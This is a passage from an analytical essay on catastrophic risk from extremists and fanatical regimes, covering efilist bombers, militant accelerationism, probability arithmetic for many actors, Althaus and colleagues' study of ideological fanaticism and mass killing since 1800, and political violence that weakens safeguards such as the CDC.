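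The FBI at first spoke of "nihilistic ideations", but nihilists deny that anything is right or wrong. Marc-André Argentino, an extremism researcher cited by Baumgartner, points out that efilists believe they have a moral duty to end sentient life. Someone who thinks killing everyone would be a kindness is closer to Smart's world-exploder than to a nihilist, and is perhaps harder to dissuade.

Bartkus may also have had help from someone who shared his views. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, of Washington state, sent him about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor, paid for another 90, and spent two weeks at his home, where they ran "experiments" in a garage. Park had written in 2016 of recruiting others to anti-natalism, and in March 2025 he was looking for people to join protests, according to court papers described in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber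 of Palm Springs* (2025). He died in federal custody in June 2025, before a court could test the allegations. If the allegations were true, Bartkus and Park, brought together by a wish for life to end, are the closest example so far of the group that Torres could not find.

### The Turner Diaries and militant accelerationism

Many people who want mass death also want some people to survive and benefit from it. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore classified dangerous agents a second time, by aim instead of motive. The aims are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. A religious believer, a racist or an environmentalist could hold any of these aims.

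*The Turner Diaries*, the neo-Nazi novel that the gallows at the Capitol on 6 January 2021 brought to mind, sets out a programme for revolution, nuclear war and genocide, but not human extinction. William Pierce, the leader of an American neo-Nazi group, published it in 1978 under a false name. Its hero, Earl Turner, belongs to an underground "Organization" at war with the US government. The Organization bombs the FBI's headquarters, hangs tens of thousands of people in Los Angeles in one day, captures nuclear missiles and uses them to provoke a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Turner dies flying a nuclear bomb into the Pentagon. In the epilogue, the victors exterminate the world's non-white peoples and make most of Asia uninhabitable with chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

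Carrying this out would mean killing most of humanity, far more people than any threshold for a global catastrophe requires. Yet nobody in the Organization would press the doomsday button. Turner dies willingly, but he does it for white people, and the button would kill them too. Asking whether someone would press the button identifies people who want human extinction, so anyone who used that test to screen for global catastrophic risk in general would miss Pierce's heroes.

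The book has had violent readers. Timothy McVeigh sold copies at gun shows, and the Order, an American neo-Nazi gang of the 1980s, took its name from the novel. But the book is fiction, and the people who built the gallows may not have read it.

Militant accelerationists have made a doctrine out of the middle of Pierce's plot. They believe that society is beyond repair and that attacks on people and infrastructure will hasten its collapse, after which they can build a new order. For the neo-Nazis of Terrorgram, a network of channels on the messaging app Telegram, that order would be a racially pure state. Baumgartner contrasts them with No Lives Matter, an offshoot of an online network that abuses and blackmails children. Followers of No Lives Matter want collapse and "total annihilation", with nothing to come after. It is hard to tell how many of them mean it, because they are united in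 large part by admiration for school shooters.

The doctrine also has followers outside the far right. Kaczynski, too, wanted to bring down the existing order. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe RISE, a radical environmental group that meant to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Its plan closely resembled Pierce's epilogue, except in who would survive.

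Accelerationists have murdered dozens of people, including 51 at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, but their attacks have not caused society to collapse. In their theory, a few attacks can provoke other people, with armies and police forces, to do most of the killing, so accelerationists do not need a weapon that can destroy the world.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Martin Rees worried about "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine", because one irrational act, or one mistake, would then be enough. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that *n* people are each able to cause a catastrophe, that each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that none of them does it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

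1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 1,000 capable people and a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for each, this comes to

1 − 0.99999^1,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1% a year. Over a century each person has a hundred chances, the exponent rises to 100,000, and the result is about 63%. To keep the risk for the century below 1%, each of the thousand would have to be a hundred times safer, with a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 10 million. No vetting system is that good, which is why the calculation alarms people.

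Torres published a similar calculation. If 500 people in a population of ten billion have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1% chance per decade of accidentally pressing it, the chance of disaster within ten years is over 99%. The same formula applies to deliberate use, but the example gives no evidence of how many people would press the button on purpose.

Torres also gave reasons to expect the number of dangerous people to rise. If the share of fanatics in the population stays the same, their number grows with the population, though Torres adds that the number of people trying to stop them does too. Climate change and rapid technological change may cause the kind of distress in which apocalyptic movements flourish. Torres suggested dates to watch, such as 2076, roughly the year 1500 in the Islamic calendar. In 1979, around the start of the Islamic year 1400, militants seized the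 Grand Mosque in Mecca, claiming that the Mahdi, Islam's messianic figure, was among them.

The calculation has serious weaknesses as an estimate of the actual risk. It treats would-be attackers as independent, but they depend on the same technologies and face the same police, and after one of them fails, governments make it harder for the rest. Uncertainty about the technology matters even more. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the weapon they all have in mind can never work, and a 10% chance that it can, in which case each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding each year. The average is still 1 in 100,000, and the risk in the first year is still about 1%. But the risk over the century falls from 63% to 10%, because in nine cases out of ten the weapon never works.

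The figure of 1,000 is also the number of people *able* to cause a catastrophe, which is easy to confuse with the number who would like to. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that a direct attack on humanity's existence would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with state backing. If nobody has the capability, *n* is zero and the result of the calculation is also zero.

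Finally, *p* has to be the chance of success, and a real attack has to get through several stages. FJehn describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) in which a bioterrorist must have a workable idea, develop and test it, avoid capture, and then scale it up to the whole world. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the chances multiply. With invented numbers, a lone attacker who has a one in ten chance at each of these four stages succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, while a well-funded institution with an even chance at each succeeds once in 16, so it would take 625 of the lone attackers to match one institution. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that powerful actors account for most of the present risk, although there are far fewer of them, and that this could change if the stages become much easier.

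When the yearly risk is small, the formula gives roughly *n* times *p*, and we know neither number to within a factor of ten. With 100 people instead of 1,000, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the risk over a century falls from 63% to about 1%. The calculation is therefore a very poor guide to the current danger, though it is still a good argument against letting such weapons spread.

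### "Agents of doom"

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks that those who search for people who want to end the world are looking in the wrong place. In an essay for the BBC, quoted by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a common source, "secretive, unchecked, power". He calls those who hold this power "agents of doom". In an interview reproduced in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he lists them as the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, and rejects the idea that humanity as a whole, or human nature, creates the threats.

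FJehn, who summarises Kemp's argument with approval, notes that the United States and Russia own almost 90% of all nuclear weapons, that an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, and that around a hundred producers account for most carbon dioxide emissions. Individuals cannot build nuclear arsenals, and no single household has a noticeable effect on the climate. The institutions capable of such harm seldom want a catastrophe. They accept the risk because it benefits them or because they fear that a rival will get ahead.

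Kemp seems right about where the capability lies now, and the Sandberg and Nelson model supports his view. But Torres asked a different question in 2016, which was who would destroy the world on purpose. Kemp's question, as Torres put it in 2023, is who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened. An oil company could rank high on Kemp's list even though it would never choose to end the world, and Bartkus, who presumably would have, does not belong on that list. Torres replied that researchers should combine the two approaches, because humanity has to survive both kinds of danger.

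Torres has since argued that the two overlap. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres writes that transhumanism and other ideologies popular in Silicon Valley would also eliminate *Homo sapiens*, and that their supporters are no less committed to this than efilists. Many of those supporters would strongly reject the description. The charge uses "extinction" broadly, to include the replacement of our species by its successors. Someone who hopes for that kind of future has no reason to kill everyone today.

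Insiders are a more straightforward overlap. FJehn expects that any weapon both extremely destructive and easy to use would come from an AI company, a biosecurity laboratory or a defence firm rather than an amateur. Kallenborn and Ackerman likewise worry about a sympathiser inside a nuclear weapons complex or an asteroid deflection mission. An employee with Bartkus's beliefs would have less to do alone, because the employer would already have completed the hardest stages of Sandberg and Nelson's model.

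## Fanatical movements that hold state power

A few governments have had both leaders who wanted to kill on a vast scale and the armies and police forces to do it. They are exceptions, since institutions with the means to cause a catastrophe have seldom wanted one, and the people most eager to end the world have so far lacked the means. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) argues that the mindset of such leaders contributed to most deaths from mass violence since 1800 and could do far more damage in the future.

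### The three traits

They define ideological fanaticism by three traits that reinforce one another:

- absolute certainty about the facts and about right and wrong;
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them";
- readiness to use any means, including brutal violence.

They think the most dangerous fanaticism requires a high level of all three. Other people could still talk a Nazi out of his beliefs if he revised them when the evidence changed (they call this imaginary person a "Bayesian Nazi"). Hatred doesn't lead to mass harm in a person who won't use violence. They also write that nobody has a motive for mass harm without hatred, but that claim is too strong. Guy Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, apparently wanted all sentient life to end because he thought it would be a kindness.

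Strong convictions alone do not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, sought allies of other races and opposed violence. Apocalyptic belief is not enough either, since some believers are passive, but it often accompanies fanaticism, as it did among the Nazis and in Islamic State.

A movement can be fanatical even when many of its members are not. Althaus and colleagues describe the typical follower as an ordinary person looking for meaning and certainty. They add that some people merely conform and others join for personal gain.

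### Fanaticism and totalitarianism

Earlier writers on this danger mostly studied political systems, above all totalitarianism. Following the political scientist Juan Linz, Althaus and colleagues place governments on a scale from liberal democracy to totalitarianism. Liberal democracies have competitive elections and checks on power. Authoritarian governments concentrate power in one leader or party but leave people some private life. Totalitarian governments, such as Stalin's Soviet Union, also impose complete ideological control, mobilise the masses and abolish almost all private life.

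They chose to study the mindset instead because they think it usually comes first. Hitler displayed all three traits in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and Lenin was already calling for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. A leader who believes that millions of people deserve to die needs a system without votes or fair trials. They also chose the mindset because future technology might let a few fanatics do enormous harm without governing a country.

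The historical argument relies on fanatics who took power, so it provides little evidence of how often fanatics build totalitarian states. Totalitarian states can also make people more fanatical. The essay itself suggests that some Nazi party members started out only mildly antisemitic and became more extreme under a system that rewarded extremism and punished dissent.

### Counting the dead since 1800

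Althaus and colleagues listed 116 atrocities since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. They counted only intentional mass killing, which excludes pandemics and accidental famines. The ten deadliest events account for 181 million deaths, or 68% of the total. Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of these, including the Taiping Rebellion, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which they split into three entries. The other two are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between the great powers, and King Leopold II's Congo, where the main motive was greed.

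The count of "eight of ten" is inexact. By a "major driver" they mean a factor they consider at least among the handful of most important causes, and they say they are not historians. The count also depends on how one divides up the events. If they had adjusted the death tolls for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the list and reduced the eight to seven. But the Second World War, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping Rebellion together account for well over 100 million deaths however one groups them, and it would be hard to argue that fanaticism played no important part in any of them.

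They also sorted the deaths by type of regime and by motive:

| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors, under any regime | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | not given | under 3% |

According to a footnote, the analysis included only events with more than 500,000 deaths, so these percentages are shares of 253 million deaths rather than the full 266 million. The difference hardly matters, because even if fanatics had caused none of the deaths in the smaller events, they would still account for 174 million deaths, or 65% of the larger total.

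The first two rows add up to 85%. The other 39 million deaths or so presumably come from cases with mixed or unclear motives.

Totalitarian regimes caused 138 million of the 174 million deaths attributed to fanatics. Fanatics without a totalitarian state killed the other 36 million or so, slightly fewer than non-fanatical actors killed. This weakens the case for giving priority to the fanatical mindset. The figures are consistent with the view that fanaticism is most lethal when combined with total control of a state, but they don't show which of the two matters more.

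### The Taiping Heavenly Kingdom

The Taiping Rebellion is the clearest case of an apocalyptic movement that gained its own army and territory. Its founder, Hong Xiuquan, was a village schoolteacher in southern China who repeatedly failed the imperial civil service examinations. After one failure, in 1837, he fell ill and had visions of an old man who ordered him to kill demons. Six years later he studied a Christian tract and concluded that the old man was God and that he himself was the younger brother of Jesus.

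Hong and a friend gathered thousands of followers in the poor hill country of Guangxi province. For several years they mainly preached and smashed idols. Then clashes with local militias and government troops turned into open war, and in January 1851 Hong proclaimed the Heavenly Kingdom of Great Peace (*Taiping* means "great peace"). By then the demons included not only spirits but also the Manchus, the north-eastern people whose Qing dynasty ruled China.

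In March 1853 the rebels captured Nanjing, one of the largest cities in China, and slaughtered its Manchu inhabitants. The city was their capital for eleven years. At various times they held large parts of five provinces along the middle and lower Yangzi, according to the map in Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018). Their government banned opium, kept men and women apart, ordered people to put their goods into a common treasury, and held civil service examinations on the Bible.

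The kingdom's leaders also fought one another. Hong's chief commander, Yang Xiuqing, went into trances in which he spoke as God the Father and gave orders to Hong himself. In 1856 rival leaders killed Yang and then thousands of his followers. After its regular troops did badly, the Qing court came to depend on new armies that provincial officials raised. These armies retook Nanjing in July 1864, a few weeks after Hong's death.

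Althaus and colleagues put the death toll at over 20 million and estimate that violence directly killed about half of these people, while hunger and disease killed most of the rest. Naked Capitalism cites the historian Cao's far higher estimate of 70 million. Both figures pass the 10 million threshold for a global catastrophe, but even 70 million was less than 6% of the people then alive, well short of the 10% threshold.

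Hong's movement did all this without modern weapons, but Qing armies contributed by massacring civilians and starving cities. Poverty and hatred of Manchu rule also drew many recruits to Hong. Attributing every death to fanaticism therefore overstates the effect of the rebels' beliefs. Those beliefs probably mattered most at the beginning, when they united scattered, discontented people in a disciplined army that would accept nothing less than the end of the dynasty.

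### A survey on eternal punishment

Fanatics in power have often tortured people more than they needed to to get information or deter others. Althaus and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of retributivism, the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. They fear that a fanatic with advanced technology could make such suffering endless, and they surveyed people to see how many would want that.

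In a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The analysis included only the 1,084 who passed the survey's checks. The statements were that if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever", that the respondent would, if able, create a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and that the world should have such a system.

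Two further questions were used to test whether people meant it. The first was how long "the most evil or extremely immoral people" should experience extreme, unbearable pain, with options from "Not at all" to "Forever". The second was what proportion of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever. The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with each statement, chose "Forever" and put the proportion at 1% or more of the world's population (1% is about 80 million people).

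| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The rates were as high in largely secular China as in religious Saudi Arabia and Turkey, so the wish does not seem to depend on belief in hell.

The survey is only weak evidence for these alarming numbers. Its respondents came from online panels that pay people to answer, and people on such panels often hurry. Only 13% of those in Pakistan passed the checks, and some of those who passed still contradicted themselves. Of those who passed, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but about half of that group did not choose "Forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer. In the main US sample, 39% were atheists or agnostics, far more than in the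 general population. With an average of only about 180 usable respondents per country, a result of 12% would have a margin of error of around five percentage points even if the samples had been random.

Above all, ticking a box about a hypothetical hell requires no sacrifice. Agreement with the first statement correlated only modestly with answers to questions meant to measure fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The survey is reasonable evidence that extreme punishment has some appeal in very different societies, but it does not measure how many people would help carry it out.

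### From fanatical rule to global catastrophe

War is the most familiar route. Wars are puzzling in theory, because both sides could usually do better by agreeing on a settlement beforehand and sparing themselves the fighting. Althaus and colleagues go through five standard explanations for why they fight anyway, and argue that fanaticism aggravates four:

- *Overconfidence.* Islamic State, with tens of thousands of fighters, took on Iraqi, Kurdish and international forces that had American support.
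- *Refusal to compromise.* People who consider a holy place or a racial ideal sacred will not accept a share of it, and may attack leaders on their own side who would. A Jewish extremist murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 for being ready to give up land.
- *Leaders who escape the costs.* Fanatics almost always set up autocracies, in which the people who choose war need not suffer from it.
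- *Promises that nobody can trust.* A threat from someone who thinks you are evil is easy to believe, and a promise from the same person is not.

The fifth explanation is that each side hides its true strength and resolve. The paper finds no clear reason why fanaticism would make this worse. The general argument is convincing, though fanatical rulers can be cautious when it suits them. Hitler and Stalin kept to their pact for almost two years before Hitler broke it.

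A fanatical government could also cause an existential catastrophe by making its rule permanent, even if most people survived. Stalin and Mao held power until they died. Foreign armies, not protesters, brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the 1970s. A totalitarian world government would face no foreign armies to overthrow it. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance that such a government will arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more at 5%. He admitted that the figure was a guess, but his reasoning is sound, because such a government would also have no freer and richer neighbours to make its subjects doubt it.

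Totalitarian governments have softened mostly when a ruler died and the successors wanted something else, as in China after Mao. Althaus and colleagues worry that advanced AI could close off this and other routes to change, because it could be used to watch everyone and might help extend a dictator's life indefinitely. Many researchers try to make AI systems do what their users intend, but this would not help if the user were a fanatical dictator, since "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia". An AI that served what its user would want after learning more and thinking longer would not necessarily help either, because a fanatic may sincerely wish to become more devout and less open to doubt.

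The argument also covers a future in which humanity spreads through space. People with different ideals could often satisfy one another by trading, and could think carefully before making irreversible choices. Fanatics would see trade as betrayal and further thought as heresy, so even a minority of them could spoil a good outcome. This part is far more speculative than the part about war.

Fanatics have much less power now than in the 1940s. In early 2026, Althaus and colleagues counted three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly governed: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these states have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Althaus and colleagues also expect dogmatism to hold such states back, as it did when Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists. Fanatics of different kinds also tend to hate each other.

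Their estimate that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views is much weaker. It includes about 400 million Muslims, based largely on support for executing people who leave Islam, and 200 to 250 million Christians. For American Christians, they relied partly on agreement that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over society, which need not involve violence. The figures for different groups are therefore not comparable.

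The United States is not on their list of fanatical states, but they worry that its main political camps increasingly treat elections as struggles for survival. On this view, the five deaths at the Capitol matter less than whether the people who planned the violence could ever have gained lasting control of the government.

### Objections to the historical case

Critics suspect that the result follows from the decision to count only intentional deaths. The logic isn't circular, because people can also kill intentionally out of greed or ambition, as in the Congo. The stated reason for the rule is that intentional killing reveals what people want, and that what powerful people want will matter more as technology gives them more control. But the rule favours the conclusion because it excludes unintentional deaths, for which non-fanatical governments bear much of the blame.

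Althaus and colleagues' most important omissions are the famines of British India, which killed about 25 to 30 million people, and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. They attribute both to terrible policies rather than an intention to starve people. They include the Soviet famine in Ukraine of 1932–33 because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse.

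Adding 30 million famine deaths in India and 30 million in the Great Leap Forward would raise the total from 253 million to 313 million. If we blame only the Chinese famine on fanaticism, fanaticism's share of the deaths falls from 69% to 65%. If we blame neither famine on it, the share falls to 56%, still a majority.

The starting date also matters, because the Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. Much of the European conquest of the Americas also took place before then. The finding therefore describes the last two centuries and may not hold for earlier periods.

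A related objection is that liberal states have also committed or supported mass killings. In 1965–66, with American encouragement, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people whom they accused of communism. A table that assigns deaths only to whoever did the killing omits American responsibility. Defenders of the fanaticism thesis can answer that the killers and their foreign backers were fanatical anticommunists who betrayed liberal principles. That may well be true, but communists similarly argue that Stalin betrayed communist principles. A better answer is that liberal states have courts, elections and a free press, which sometimes expose and stop such crimes. These safeguards protect a country's own citizens far better than foreigners.

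Others think conquest explains more than fanaticism does. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, a critic argued that the Mongols simply wanted an empire, tolerated other religions, and killed enormous numbers of people because they had found a very effective way to fight. European colonisers likewise had better weapons than the people they conquered. On this view, conquerors would often have killed just as many people without their ideology. A reply cited scholars who think Genghis Khan believed heaven had destined him to rule the world, and pointed out that the period of greatest American dominance, from about 1990 to 2015, was unusually peaceful.

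In *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, Eswaran (2021) attributes mass atrocities to both the desire for territory and the division of people into "us" and "them", which can operate at once. In data for 1800–2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, and religion more strongly than ethnicity. We can't tell from these associations how many people would have died without the ideology.

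Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, poses the most serious challenge to the view that utopian dreams and extraordinary hatreds are the main cause of mass killing. He agrees that ideology is essential and rejects the idea that governments kill civilians simply because it is useful. Stalin's purge of the Red Army, for example, left it badly weakened when Germany invaded, and the Guatemalan army's massacres of Maya villagers drove many survivors to join the guerrillas. But Leader Maynard thinks mass killing grows out of ordinary concerns about security, which hardliners push to extremes by describing civilians as threats and criminals and insisting that there is no alternative.

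If Leader Maynard is right, a government could commit mass murder without looking fanatical beforehand, and its officials would talk about emergencies and national defence, as officials everywhere do. His account seems to fit Guatemala better than the Taiping, who wanted to remake the world. Analysts who looked only for the three traits would probably miss a government like Guatemala's until the killing had begun.

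### Proposed remedies

Althaus and colleagues admit most of their remedies are familiar and none of the political ones stands out as exceptionally promising. They want to protect democracy, above all in the United States, and reduce the polarisation in which each side's extremists confirm the other side's fears. Their suggestions include proportional representation, because parties that may need each other as coalition partners have a reason not to call each other evil. They also want to promote classical liberal principles such as free debate, equal rights and the separation of powers. They prefer these to the ideals of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which much of their audience belongs, partly because they think the movement itself could turn fanatical.

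They also recommend international cooperation, because fanatics have mostly come to power through coups and revolutions, often after great wars. This is in tension with their proposal to use export controls to keep advanced computer chips away from fanatical regimes. They acknowledge that such controls could strain relations with China.

They expect more from measures aimed directly at AI, such as better protection against the theft of AI models, safeguards against AI-enabled coups, and training that makes AI systems truthful and compassionate. For the longer term, they propose a kind of constitution for humanity, whose most important article would forbid deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They leave open how to enforce it.

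## Political violence as a threat to other safeguards

Some researchers thought the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 was relevant to global catastrophic risk, even though the crowd did not want to end the world and never controlled a state. In their view, even fairly small-scale violence aimed at something as ordinary as an election result can make a nuclear war or a badly handled pandemic more likely.

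### Two responses to the Capitol attack

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *January Newsletter* (2021) summarized the think tank's new statement. It described the attack as "terrible in its own right" and listed "several links to global catastrophic risk". One was "visions of global genocide against non-whites". Another was disinformation, because the systems that spread it also undermine efforts to address climate change and COVID-19.

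The genocide link concerns what some of the attackers may have hoped for. The gallows reminded scholars of the genocidal novel *The Turner Diaries*, but they are thin evidence that anyone hoped for genocide, since angry protesters have long used gallows as props. Anyone in the crowd who did want a global genocide would have needed to take over a government first, so this link fits better with the argument about fanatics in power. The disinformation link is a better example of a risk factor because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting a catastrophe.

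The Institute also described the attack as part of a longer pattern in which right-wing extremists had been the main source of terrorism in the United States since September 2001. It added that it opposed all political violence. The pattern matters little to the argument about safeguards, because a left-wing attack can distract a government just as much as a right-wing one.

Three weeks after the attack, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published its yearly Doomsday Clock statement, *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021). The Clock shows how close the Bulletin's board of experts thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The board wrote that the attack had renewed "legitimate concerns" about leaders having sole control of nuclear weapons, and urged Joe Biden to give up that control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, also called for limits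 on it. The Bulletin's board blamed the riot on false stories of a stolen election, and called the corruption of public information a "threat multiplier" that makes every other danger harder to manage.

Yet the board left the Clock at 100 seconds to midnight, where it had stood since January 2020. It thought the bad news might have justified moving the hands closer, but it welcomed Biden's election, his return to the Paris climate agreement and his offer to extend New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. The attack could have mattered more directly, because if the rioters had succeeded, someone other than Biden would have been making these decisions. People who preferred Trump's policies will disagree that this would have been worse.

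The board sets the Clock by judgement, not measurement, and it gave no figure for how much the attack had added to the chance of nuclear war. By 2026 it was more concerned with governments. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) says that the rise of autocracies is not itself an existential threat but is a "threat accelerant", because it impedes international cooperation and makes leaders less accountable.

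### Existential spoilers

Kallenborn and Ackerman explain in more detail how limited violence could have global consequences. One route is what they call an existential spoiler, an attack that sabotages a measure protecting humanity from some other catastrophe. They imagine a NASA mission to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. If a terrorist group's sympathiser inside NASA delayed the mission for too long, the asteroid could kill everyone, even though the group had not directly harmed anyone.

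Most terrorists have no reason to attempt this. People fighting over their country's abortion law, for example, would gain nothing from an asteroid impact. But saboteurs could also cause a catastrophe without intending to. Radical environmentalists who think geoengineering damages nature might sabotage a project that artificially cools the planet. If the project was holding off extreme warming, they would have removed a safeguard against it.

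The attack might be fairly easy, since small arms or explosives could be enough to break up an international summit, but timing it is much harder. Leaders can hold a climate summit again a few weeks later, and warming takes decades, so the attack would kill people without changing much else. An asteroid mission may not be able to wait, but it matters only when an asteroid is coming. In 2022 astronomers found an asteroid between 1.1 and 2.3 kilometres across, and they don't expect it to cross Earth's orbit for centuries. A spoiler therefore works only against a safeguard that has no substitute, and only while everyone depends on it, so Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend duplicates, such as asteroid missions run by allied countries and additional seed banks.

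They also recommend screening staff for extreme misanthropy, since an insider could do the most damage. In *Domestic Terrorist Plots Against the U.S. Government*, Chenoweth, Kolbe and colleagues similarly worry that violent nationalists in government jobs might steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant. They acknowledge that most of the violence so far has been limited in scope.

Actual attacks on safeguards have fallen far short of Kallenborn and Ackerman's scenarios. Timothy Wilson, an American neo-Nazi, was planning to bomb a hospital that treated COVID-19 patients when he died in a shootout in March 2020. According to the University of Maryland, he saw the pandemic as a chance to hasten the collapse of society. That is close to a spoiler's motive, but the United States has thousands of hospitals, and losing one would probably have had little effect on its ability to respond to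 the pandemic.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that leads the American response to epidemics, is a more important target. On 8 August 2025, Patrick Joseph White, 30, tried to enter its Atlanta headquarters. Guards turned him away, and he shot at the buildings from across the street. He killed a police officer and then himself. PBS's *Shooter attacked CDC headquarters to protest COVID-19 vaccines, authorities say* (2025) reported more than 180 shots, and Michigan Public (2025) later reported more than 500.

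PBS's *CDC shooter believed COVID vaccine was harmful* (2025) reports that White blamed the COVID-19 vaccine for making him depressed and suicidal. He had written that he wanted to make the public aware of his "discontent with the vaccine". He therefore seems to have wanted publicity more than to stop the agency's work, which would mean he was not a spoiler in Kallenborn and Ackerman's sense. According to CBS News, he had also recently talked of suicide, which makes it harder to say how much his false belief about the vaccine contributed to the attack.

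### Systemic harm

Violence can also weaken safeguards when nobody means it to. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this systemic harm, and they describe three forms.

Political violence can impede mitigation, the work of preventing or limiting other catastrophes. For example, terrorists might use synthetic biology to make a pathogen that kills many people, though nowhere near everyone. Alarmed governments might then ban or severely restrict research in the field, leaving scientists without the tools to fight a much worse natural pandemic. This would require restrictions that last for years in most of the countries that do such research, followed by a pandemic that the research could have stopped. The restrictions might also prevent a second attack, so it isn't clear that their overall effect would be harmful.

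Intimidation can have a similar effect by driving people out of their jobs. McCord, a former Justice Department official, told members of Congress that threats against election officials had led to their highest turnover in at least 25 years. The same could happen at the CDC. In a letter after the shooting, hundreds of current and former federal health employees accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of contributing to "harassment and violence" against its staff by spreading false claims about vaccines. If experienced epidemiologists leave out of fear, the next outbreak may well spread further. But the employees also accused Kennedy of dismantling the public health system, and leadership decisions can remove far more experts than an attack can frighten away. Exit surveys could help to separate these two causes of staff losses.

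The CDC's director predicted that the Capitol attack would be a "surge event" for COVID-19. In *Political Violence, Risk Aversion, and Non-Localized Disease Spread*, the economists Dave, McNichols and Sabia (2021) tried to measure its effect on the pandemic, using anonymised smartphone data to track visitors to the Capitol, the Ellipse and the National Mall. They found no evidence of a substantial increase in cases in Washington over the following month, probably because residents stayed at home. But cases grew significantly faster in the counties the protesters had come from, as DCist reports.

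This is some evidence that the day's events helped to spread the virus, but violence may have had little to do with it. The phones included those of people who listened to Trump's speech and went home, and a peaceful rally of the same size might have spread the virus just as far. Counties that sent many protesters may also already have been less careful about COVID-19. The only effect that plausibly came from the violence was that residents stayed indoors, which would have slowed the virus.

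The second form of systemic harm is the diversion of money and attention from other risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government devoted enormous amounts of both to terrorism. Another such shift could leave less for safeguards such as asteroid defence. The shift would matter only if the money would otherwise have gone towards preventing a catastrophe, and if the danger arrived before the government's attention returned. Political violence can also increase spending on a safeguard. American spending on biodefence rose steeply after 2001, partly because someone had posted anthrax to journalists and senators that autumn. The Capitol attack doesn't seem to have distracted Congress for long. Despite Trump's impeachment and trial, Congress had passed a $1.9 trillion pandemic relief law by mid-March 2021.

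The third form is overreaction. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a government that hastily removes the safeguards from a superintelligent AI to hunt down a terrorist group. They also describe a long cycle of attacks and repression, which would weaken the world as a whole only if it went on in many countries at once. A would-be dictator might use an attack as a pretext, as the Nazis used the Reichstag fire of 1933. The resulting dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only if it took over the world and never ended.

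War between nuclear-armed states is a more realistic danger. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and in May the two countries attacked each other with drones and missiles for four days, amid what the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called "nuclear brinkmanship". Escalation like this requires two hostile nuclear powers, an attack that one of them blames on the other, and leaders who feel they must retaliate. Few other places meet all three conditions.

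Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm by any route, at least in the near to medium term. They note that the easiest attacks usually depend most on luck. A crude assassination could set off a war between great powers, but only if many other things went wrong. However, they were judging the risk of extinction or the collapse of civilisation. A war that killed 50 million people would be a global catastrophe by the 10 million death threshold, and fewer things would need to go wrong for it to happen. The argument that terrorism could cause systemic harm is therefore stronger for global catastrophic risk than for existential risk.

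### The arithmetic of a short crisis

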